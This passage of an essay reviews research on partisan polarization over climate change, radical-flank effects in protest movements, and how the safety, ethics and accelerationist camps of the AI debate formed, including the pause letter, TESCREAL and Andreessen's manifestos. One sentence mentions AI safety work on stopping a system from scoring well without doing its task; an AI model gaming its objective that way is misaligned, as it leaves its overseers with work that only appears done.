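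Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether politicians were responsible for doubts about climate change by comparing them with doubts about evolution. Many American conservatives doubt both, but party leaders argue far more about climate. Conservatives who took in more news were more sceptical about climate change, while their views on evolution did not depend on how much news they took in. If they simply distrusted science, following the news should have made little difference to either belief. The United States was also the only country Tesler compared where interest in politics predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

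Merkley and Stecula emphasize that Democratic leaders repelled Republican voters, whereas Tesler's experiment suggests that Republican leaders might have persuaded them. Both explanations could be right. Guber describes an earlier study in which Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Average opinion hardly changed, but the first signs of a party divide appeared as people followed the leaders they trusted.

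Democratic leaders talk most about climate when a treaty or a bill is pending, which is also when industry lobbies hardest and Republican leaders attack the proposal. Judging from the news data alone, a rise in scepticism at such times could be a reaction to any of these, and the experiments only partly resolve the ambiguity. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the essay, one contributor defended the older explanation, arguing that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who speaks in caveats.

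Even if Merkley and Stecula are right, that doesn't show that Gore should have kept quiet. Guber suspects that he emboldened the opposition, but belief in warming rose by 30 points among Democrats between 1998 and 2008, and without that rise their party would have had less reason to pass any climate law. The evidence more clearly supports recruiting messengers from the other party as well than it supports silence.

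### Dislike of the remedies

Some people may doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014 and tested it in small experiments of 120 to 188 participants each. In one, people read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century, together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, and 55 percent did when it was free-market green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. In another experiment, liberals who favoured gun control showed a similar aversion, playing down the danger of violent burglary when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

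The history fits this account fairly well. Guber cites research from 1998 which found that liberals and conservatives worried about the environment to a similar degree but differed over spending and regulation. They therefore disagreed about the remedies before they disagreed about the facts. A binding treaty threatened economic growth, free markets and national sovereignty, which conservatives openly valued, so many of them had reasons to resist it that were unrelated to insults or to Gore.

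However, Republicans had disliked regulation since at least the Reagan years, and in 1997 they were still as likely as Democrats to think warming had begun. Their dislike of regulation can't explain why their beliefs later changed unless something linked the two. Kyoto made the remedy concrete, think tanks supplied arguments against the science, and party leaders told voters which side the party was on. The three explanations work better together, and no study has shown how much of the partisan gap each one explains.

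### Did alarm backfire?

Other critics blame the tone of the warnings. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that forecasts of catastrophe threaten people's belief that the world is just, and that some people reject the forecasts to protect that belief. According to Scientific American's *Is Climate Change Too Scary?*, 97 Berkeley students, most of them women, read an article on global warming in the first experiment. Every version opened with the same facts from the UN's climate panel, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions. The apocalyptic ending made readers more sceptical, particularly those who believed most strongly in a just world, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*. In a second experiment, with 45 volunteers recruited through Craigslist, Feinberg and Willer reported that strengthening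 people's belief in a just world also made them more sceptical.

Ten years later, the same researchers and two colleagues returned to the question in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the first studies were too small to detect such an effect reliably and that public opinion had changed since. They proposed new versions with 6,860 participants in total, nearly fifty times as many as before.

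Large experiments on related messages give little sign of a general backfire. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* showed some of its 10,527 participants a message that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The two versions worked equally well. Both reduced misperceptions of what scientists think by about half a standard deviation, but they raised belief in climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and did not directly increase support for public action. Both worked better on people with right-leaning views or little trust in climate scientists, who had more to learn from them. The messages may have avoided polarizing people because they reported the views of scientists rather than those of a party.

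Gloomy climate messages do seem to spread. Researchers tested several messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries and reported in Resilience that a "doom and gloom" message did the most to make people share climate information on social media. But sharing information doesn't show that people believe it, and a message that circulates widely among supporters may not affect anyone else.

Even so, alarm does not explain the party gap well. Feinberg and Willer studied belief in a just world, which is not the same as being a Republican, and Democrats became more convinced after hearing the same warnings. If the warnings backfired with only one party, the reason would have to be the messenger or the proposed remedy.

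### Climate law in the United States

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have set a shrinking limit on emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. Senate Democrats gave up on the plan in July 2010 without holding a vote.

Some leading Republicans had supported cap and trade. Bush had signed a similar scheme for acid rain in 1990, and John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had proposed one for greenhouse gases. Dunlap wondered that year whether McCain's candidacy would win over other Republicans. Instead, according to McCright and Dunlap, scepticism about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates by 2010. The change looks like negative polarization, but it could have other causes. A limit on carbon would have affected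 much more of the economy than one on acid rain, and unemployment was close to 10 percent. Democrats from coal states also objected. Democrats held 59 Senate seats in 2010 and needed 60 votes to end debate, so even a united party would have needed one Republican vote.

Twelve years later, in August 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without a single Republican vote in either chamber. It provided roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits and other subsidies. Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and Vice-President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut the act back, and Vice-President JD Vance broke another 50–50 tie. Their law ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects, though it kept some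 support for nuclear power and batteries.

Much of the money from the 2022 act had gone to Republican districts, and in March 2025 a group of 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the energy credits. Almost all of the 21 later voted for the law that cut the credits. Party loyalty is one reason, but the law also contained tax cuts they wanted, and reducing the credits helped pay for those. The votes therefore can't show how much hostility to a Democratic climate law mattered.

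A law passed by one party is not certain to be reversed, either. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, also passed without a Republican vote in 2010, and the Senate narrowly failed to repeal it in 2017, after millions of people had come to depend on it. The climate subsidies had less than three years to build such support. A party that acts alone can pass a law sooner, but it has to expect that its opponents will later have the votes and a motive to undo it. Guber wrote in 2013 that a partisan campaign might win some voters and repel others, while a bipartisan one would commit activists to slower and smaller changes.

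### Britain's Climate Change Act

British politicians sought support from both major parties and did not have to accept a weaker law to get it. Conservative opposition leader David Cameron called for a climate law in 2006, partly to modernize his party's image. The Labour government introduced one, and the House of Commons passed it in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The Climate Change Act required an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. It also established legal limits on emissions for five-year periods and an independent committee to advise governments and report on their progress. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero, meaning that any remaining emissions must be balanced by removals.

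The consensus later weakened. In September 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, citing the cost to families. His successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, said in March 2025 that reaching net zero by 2050 was impossible without a serious fall in living standards, and in October she promised to repeal the act. By then the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party to their right that rejected the target altogether. Labour was in office, and the act was still in force at the end of 2025.

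The British act had survived several changes of government, while the American subsidies did not survive one intact. The act had no special legal protection, and any Commons majority could have tried to repeal it. For most of that time neither large party wanted to, and Cameron's early support had made it hard for Conservatives to treat the law as a Labour project. But the two laws also differed in substance. The British act bound future governments to targets and at first cost most voters little, whereas the American one spent money that the next majority wanted for something else. The British parties began to disagree over climate policy once the targets affected people's cars and boilers, which is roughly what solution aversion would predict.

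## Research on radical flanks, 1984 to 2026

A radical flank is a group within a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the rest. In the movements for nuclear disarmament and climate action, for example, some people have lobbied politicians and others have blocked roads. Researchers call a radical flank's effect positive if it raises support for the movement's moderate groups and negative if it lowers that support.

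Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, list three ways a group can be more radical than its allies. It can use more forceful methods, seek greater change, or use harsher rhetoric and refuse to compromise. Demonization is of the third kind. Most research on radical flanks is about forceful methods, so it applies only indirectly to the AI debate, which has consisted mostly of words.

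### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He studied how much money seven American civil rights organizations received from outside sources such as foundations, churches, companies and the government. The National Urban League was the most moderate of the seven, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) was the most radical. Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990) reviewed Haines's later book on the subject.

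The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement as a whole received far more in the 1960s than before. After 1965 the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had prompted white donors to support the moderates, although many people believed they had caused a white backlash against them. He made a similar argument about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met old demands of the moderate groups. Congress passed both during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual, legal methods.

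The evidence has large gaps. According to Morgan, 46 percent of the income figures were estimates or missing, and the data did not cover the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although Haines thought these groups had made moderates more acceptable. Timing alone can't establish the cause. Donors may have given more because the moderates were winning, or because they had watched police attack peaceful marchers on television. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that the causation could run the other way, with a group turning to radical tactics because a moderate rival is taking its supporters and publicity.

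### Contrast and assimilation

Radical groups could affect support for moderate ones through two psychological mechanisms, which predict opposite results. One is contrast, in which a moderate group looks more reasonable beside a radical one. The other is assimilation, in which people judge the whole movement by its radicals, so the moderates lose support.

Simpson and colleagues tested these predictions in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Two of the three researchers, Willer and Feinberg, had also run the early experiments on dire climate messages. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. Everyone read the same description of the second, moderate group, but the researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda independently. Some people therefore read about a group with radical demands and peaceful methods, and others about one with moderate demands and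 radical methods.

The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The moderate agenda was improving conditions on factory farms, and the radical one was ending all use of animals for food. Moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. Radical tactics included blocking traffic, pouring animal blood on delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The moderate agenda was phasing out some uses of fossil fuels over 15 years, and the radical one was ending all use within a year. The radical activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

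In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 69.3 out of 100 when the other group used moderate tactics and 73.2 when it used radical ones. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied, makes it comparable with results on other scales:

(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

In the animal rights experiment, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was 1.70, so this effect was also 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

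In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the gain for moderates. Radical demands lowered support for the group that made them by 1.93 points and did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people treat a group's actions as better evidence about it than its statements, which it can tailor to its audience.

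The other answers fit the contrast explanation. People who read about radical tactics rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, even though the group was described the same way, and they identified with it more. The effect did not depend on which party they supported. The radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause, but in the animal rights experiment they did not increase it either.

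Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours contrast, because people read about the two groups one right after the other. If more time had passed, readers might have carried their dislike of the first group over to the second. The moderates in these stories also faced no opponent who told the public that the two groups were the same.

### Later experiments

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments with invented newspaper articles. In the British experiment, the articles described students protesting their university's cuts to sustainable food. Support for a peaceful group was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when a second group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the second group harassed people and injured a security guard. This effect, 0.50 standard deviations, was more than three times as large as in the earlier experiments.

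In the American experiment, about a campaign against fracking, the moderates gained only 0.16, which was not statistically significant. Instead, people supported a violent group less when the article also described a peaceful one than when both groups were violent. The moderates' gain was statistically significant among participants who sympathized with environmental causes, but the difference between sympathizers and others was too uncertain to rely on.

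In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025), a researcher at Stanford, then repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03, which is practically zero. The sample was just large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, but much too small for one of 0.14. In an earlier plan, Kane calculated that a reliable test of the American result would need 615 people in each condition. The failed replication therefore casts doubt on the large British effect, or at least on whether it applies to Americans, but is only weak evidence against a small one.

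The table compares the five results. It counts only the participants who were part of the comparison, and gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, US, 2022 | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Climate, US, 2022 | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| University food, UK, 2024 | 319 | 0.50 |
| Fracking, US, 2024 | 305 | 0.16 (not significant) |
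| University food, US, 2025 | 127 | 0.03 (not significant) |

The average of these results, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.17. That is probably too high, because it leaves out a French experiment with more participants than all five combined. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens either no protest or one of four kinds: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. They found no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. If they divided the participants evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.14 quite reliably.

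A German experiment also found no effect on moderates. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave about 1,700 people a report of a climate protest next to the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in the others they blocked the adjacent street. Support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park and below 6 for the street. But the blockade changed neither support for their demands nor feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group. The participants were volunteers, more often male and left-wing than Germans in general, and many had probably made up their minds already. Almost a quarter of those who read about the park later wrongly recalled that the protesters had blocked a street.

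Assimilation seems more likely when moderates and radicals take part in the same event. In an experiment reported in *Extremist Beliefs, Violent Tactics, or Both?*, Joly asked a representative sample of Germans about demonstrations against COVID-19 restrictions. When one faction used violence, respondents felt worse about the protesters and were more willing to ban future demonstrations by the same group. In the experiments that found contrast, the moderates had their own name, methods and activities, so participants could easily tell them apart from the radicals.

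These experiments also gave conflicting results on whether extreme tactics damage the cause itself. In five of the six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), extreme tactics made people less supportive of a movement's central aim. The French study found the same for policies such as a carbon tax. The German blockade had no such effect, and neither did the protests in two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the two smaller studies found that the activists became less popular but the wider climate movement did not. The most consistent result is that people dislike the disruptive group.

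### A motorway blockade and a hundred news articles

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance, so it surveyed people just before the campaign and surveyed 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, described it to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach."

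The rise alone isn't strong evidence, because the UN climate conference COP27 was taking place at the same time and may have made people more interested in environmental groups. The researchers therefore looked at individuals, and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The same people did not become more supportive of climate policies, which is some evidence that they were not just reacting to news of the conference. But people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, so those who followed the news closely that fortnight could have learned more about both groups without awareness of Just Stop Oil causing support for Friends of the Earth.

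Social Change Lab also found signs of issue polarization. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among people who didn't. This pattern was clear for overall levels of awareness, but not for changes during the campaign. If the relationship is causal, an average effect close to zero could hide support rising in one group and falling in the other.

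In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from a larger British study. It used 100 real articles about disruptive environmental protests, selected at random from mainstream news and weighted towards those with more readers. Each of 2,573 people read one article, while a control group of 649 read none. Reading an article raised the share of people who named the environment as one of the country's top problems by 13 percentage points, from 13 percent. It also raised support for three environmental policies by 3 points, from 47 percent, but reduced the share who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5 points, from 54 percent.

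This trial did not measure support for moderate groups, so it can't confirm or refute a flank effect. The fall in environmentalist identity looks more like assimilation than contrast, since readers distanced themselves from environmentalists in general, though the researchers suspect that many readers only meant they were not like the activists in the article. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues which result mattered more, six leaned towards the gain in policy support, one chose the loss of identity, and five thought it was too uncertain to judge. It is unclear whether the effects of one article would build up over years of coverage or disappear within days.

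### Violence, votes and revolutions

Haines measured donations, which come mainly from people who already have some sympathy for a movement, but elections also depend on people who have none. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent protests, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked them, directed news coverage and public concern towards civil rights. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started the violence, attention shifted to crime and disorder.

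Places that had riots differed from other places in many ways, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the riots' effect on voting. Rain keeps people indoors, and it fell on some American cities but not others in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King. By comparing these cities, he estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans that November and probably decided the presidential election. The method assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only through the protests.

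Haines and Wasow could both be right. Radicals may have led liberal donors to give more to moderate groups while driving other white voters towards a party that promised law and order. Chenoweth and Schock draw a similar distinction between resources that help a movement operate, such as money, and the political results it wants.

Chenoweth and Schock studied the outcomes of 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Campaigns were no more likely to succeed when an armed group was fighting in the same country at the same time. There was some evidence of indirect harm, because fewer people took part in campaigns that had an armed struggle alongside them, and smaller campaigns succeeded less often. However, repression could explain the lower participation, since the most repressive governments may both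 provoke armed resistance and frighten people away from demonstrations. Chenoweth and Schock also compared individual cases, and judged that armed groups had harmed the 1988 uprising in Burma but had both helped and harmed the campaign against apartheid in South Africa between 1983 and 1994.

Chamberlain and Madsen published a systematic review of the flank studies in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found that radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderates, and that a negative effect is more likely when the radicals are violent. An unpopular radical group can still help moderates, as long as people find its concerns understandable and don't think it has crossed a moral line. No meta-analysis up to 2026 appears to have combined the flank studies into one estimate. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review, lists a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani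 and colleagues, but it compares violent with nonviolent movements and doesn't cover how one group affects another.

### Extreme demands and harsh words

A few studies are closer to the AI debate because the radicals in them relied on arguments and demands. In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed the language of news coverage after McKibben, a writer and activist, and his group 350.org began pressing universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The campaign made limited progress in the debate, but previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention and came to seem more legitimate. News coverage may not reflect public support, however, and no federal carbon tax followed.

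*Centrist by Comparison* (2017) reports six survey experiments on policy proposals. When people heard an extreme proposal, mainstream policies on the same political side looked more centrist and gained support. This seems to conflict with the finding by Simpson and colleagues that a radical agenda did not increase support for moderate groups. Perhaps people judge how centrist a policy is by comparing it with other policies, but judge a group mainly by what it does. If so, a call to halt AI development worldwide might make compulsory audits look modest without making the organizations that propose them more popular.

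Neither study isolates the effect of hostility, which is distinct from how much a group demands. People can politely demand a halt, or call their opponents liars while advocating weak rules. Some evidence comes from a single case study of the American anti-abortion movement, published in 2005 by the sociologist Deana Rohlinger. According to Chenoweth and Schock, she found that moderate organizations could benefit from the more extreme rhetoric of rigid ones, but had to distance themselves once those groups turned to violence. None of the studies above compared groups that had the same demands and methods and differed only in how they talked about their opponents, though an experiment could easily do this.

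### Legislators, companies and opponents

Experiments usually measure what members of the public think a few minutes after reading a text. Simpson and colleagues justify measuring public opinion on the grounds that protesters often win over the public before they change the law. Legislators can also react directly. In *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), McCammon, Bergner and Arch studied the campaign for an equal legal rights amendment to the Texas constitution. Open conflict between the moderate and radical wings of the state's women's movement made the difference between them easier to see. This helped the moderates, who could publicly distance themselves from the radicals when they appealed to politicians. Texas adopted the amendment in 1972.

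The British evidence is mixed. The Commons Library's *The Impacts of Climate Activism* mentions research linking a government insulation scheme to Insulate Britain's road blockades, but calls the evidence on policy only suggestive. The scheme began in 2023, after a steep rise in energy bills that gave ministers another reason to act. That year Parliament also passed the Public Order Act, which created new offences aimed at disruptive protest. In July 2024 a court sentenced five activists to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 campaign, though an appeal court later shortened the terms. The survey that found a gain for Friends of the Earth could not measure legal consequences like these.

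Almost none of the flank experiments test how companies respond. A company attacked by radicals might open talks with a moderate group to isolate the radicals, or it might spend more on security and lobbying and stop talking to both. Its employees may react differently from the public because they are among the people being attacked. This gap is serious for AI because safety advocates want AI company employees to raise concerns, change employers or support regulation.

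Opponents can also adapt. Joly and colleagues, citing research on animal rights campaigns, suggest that disruption may do less harm early on, before its targets have organized a counter-movement. Once organized, opponents have an obvious reason to present moderates and radicals as one group. Simpson and colleagues expect this tactic to weaken the positive effect of a radical flank and perhaps reverse it, but their experiments did not test that prediction.

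In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, suggested that Just Stop Oil was writing the Labour Party's energy policy. He could cite a businessman who had given money to both. Labour won the next election easily. Voters may have rejected the accusation or cared more about other things. Similarly, Reagan's claims about foreign agents had not visibly reduced support for the nuclear freeze. In Germany, right-wing populist media tended to treat climate protest in general as criminal, including that of Fridays for Future, according to research summarized by the University of Hamburg. Readers of such outlets may never get the information they would need to contrast moderate groups with radical ones.

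How well people know a movement probably matters too. Social Change Lab thinks positive flank effects may work best in large movements whose moderate and radical factions are easy to tell apart. Most British adults have heard of Friends of the Earth, but few people anywhere could name a moderate AI safety organization. Someone who first hears about AI risk through news of an attack on an AI company would have no moderate group to compare with the attacker.

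## How the camps in the AI debate formed, 2014 to 2023

For most of the decade before 2023, the people who worried that AI might destroy humanity were a small group of specialists, and most other AI researchers took little notice of them. By the end of 2023, two other camps openly opposed them, and people in all three camps had insulting names for the others.

### Separate beginnings

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent AI would be very hard to control and that people had to solve this problem before building one. Yudkowsky had been making a similar case online for years. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities turned part of the worry into ordinary engineering questions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their five problems was how to stop a system from scoring well without doing its task.

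Much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who think that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. For a longtermist, extinction is far worse than other disasters because it prevents all later generations, so even a small chance of it deserves attention. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community grew through student groups, career advice, web forums, forecasting and research prizes. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a major donor, but his grant-making fund closed that November when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the community avoided academia's problems by building its own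 institutions, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Its shared donors, forums and beliefs later made it easy for opponents to portray it as a sect.

AI ethics research grew out of work on biased algorithms and the social effects of technology. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs was wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell two months later. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru and Mitchell therefore had personal reasons to distrust AI companies,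 and were wary of safety researchers who worked closely with those companies.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, though about half of these people had used keywords from both. Some separation would be expected between any two specialities, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers dislike each other.

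### The pause letter and its critics

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major company paused. Musk had registered a new AI company earlier that month, so some people suspected he had signed to hold back competitors.

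The institute had cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper as evidence. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and called longtermism a "dangerous ideology". They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do, and they wanted the workers, artists and migrants whom AI already affects to have a say. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

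Both groups rejected leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and both wanted new regulation, so their quarrel was partly affective polarization. But they also disagreed on substance. Gebru and her colleagues thought the risks from "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, and a pause aimed at those risks would have done little about the harms they cared about.

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in Time that a six-month pause was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments, he wrote, should be willing to enforce the ban by bombing a rogue data centre. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, but the airstrikes became the best-known part of his proposal. In the terms of flank research, he made the Future of Life Institute look moderate but also gave opponents a position to attribute to everyone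 who worried about AI.

On 30 May a much broader group signed a one-sentence statement. It said that governments and others should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", as they do pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The first signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement proposed no policy, so company heads and their critics could both sign it.

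Other people were suspicious because company heads had signed. A company that warns of extinction makes its products sound powerful, and it can appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on copyright, privacy or pay. Those motives could explain why Altman signed, but not why Bengio did, since he ran no AI company, or why Hinton left Google that month to speak more freely.

### TESCREAL and the false binary

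In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term TESCREAL for the beliefs they saw behind the race to build human-level AI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly about improving or transcending the human species, and Gebru and Torres trace the whole set to eugenics. They apply the term to both safety advocates and accelerationists, because both expect AI to determine humanity's long-term future. Andreessen cheerfully adopted the label, according to Prospect.

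The label "TESCREAL" is useful for intellectual history, since many of the people involved read the same books and attended the same events, but it is less useful for judging whether they are right. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, calls the beliefs loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. Someone can worry about losing control of AI without accepting any of the seven ideologies, and an idea with bad origins can still be true.

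*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to mediate between the two sides, and it lists the grievances of each. Ethics critics say that safety researchers come from a few elite universities, make up probabilities without evidence and "hijack" attention and money. Safety researchers complain that critics answer them with words like "fetish" and "spicy autocorrect" instead of arguments. The subject was so sensitive that the three writers withheld some references to protect individuals and thanked none of their reviewers by name.

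They argue that the two stereotypes do not describe most people. Members of both groups distrust companies' promises, support many of the same rules and fear that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. On other questions, such as whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, opinions do not split between the ethics and safety groups.

Bristow and colleagues accept that the two sides have real differences, mainly over how likely AI is to escape control. This affects how urgent people think the problem is and whether they believe the other side is sincere. The sides also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to focus on the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics critics give priority to those who are worst off. Treating these tendencies as two teams risks leaving fewer people who can surprise their own side by agreeing with the other.

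This is a good argument against the stereotypes, but groups with much in common can still compete for the same grants and legislators' time. The complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms can be partly tested. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people saw different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. The experiments measured only public concern, so funders and regulators may still have been distracted.

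### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's enemies

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 with a name that plays on effective altruism. Its best-known founder used the pseudonym Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and started an AI hardware company. Verdon and his friends argued from physics that life and civilization grow by capturing more energy, and that markets and AI continue this growth. They thought central control of AI would lead to tyranny, so they wanted many competing systems instead of a few licensed ones. Supporters added "e/acc" to their profile names and called their opponents "decels", which made a view about policy a visible identity.

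Marc Andreessen gave the movement money, fame and a more conventional economic argument. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) predicted that AI would raise wages, speed up science and give every child a patient tutor. He called the fear that AI would kill everyone a "category error", because software is not alive and has no goals of its own. He compared supporters of regulation to the "Baptists" who backed the American ban on alcohol out of conviction and the "bootleggers" who backed it because they profited from it. In his view, sincere safety advocates were helping large AI companies get rules that would shut out start-ups and open-source developers.

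That argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious, and many ethics critics shared the suspicion of large companies. But Andreessen also wrote that AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk had become a "cult". He attributed Yudkowsky's position on airstrikes to the "Baptists" in general. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, objected in his notes on the essay that Yudkowsky was hardly typical.

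In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that his enemies were "not bad people" but bad ideas, then listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign". He described deceleration as a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death, and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* reported that critics worried his outlook encouraged "recklessness". The reviewer in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* expected to be labelled a "decel" for disagreeing.

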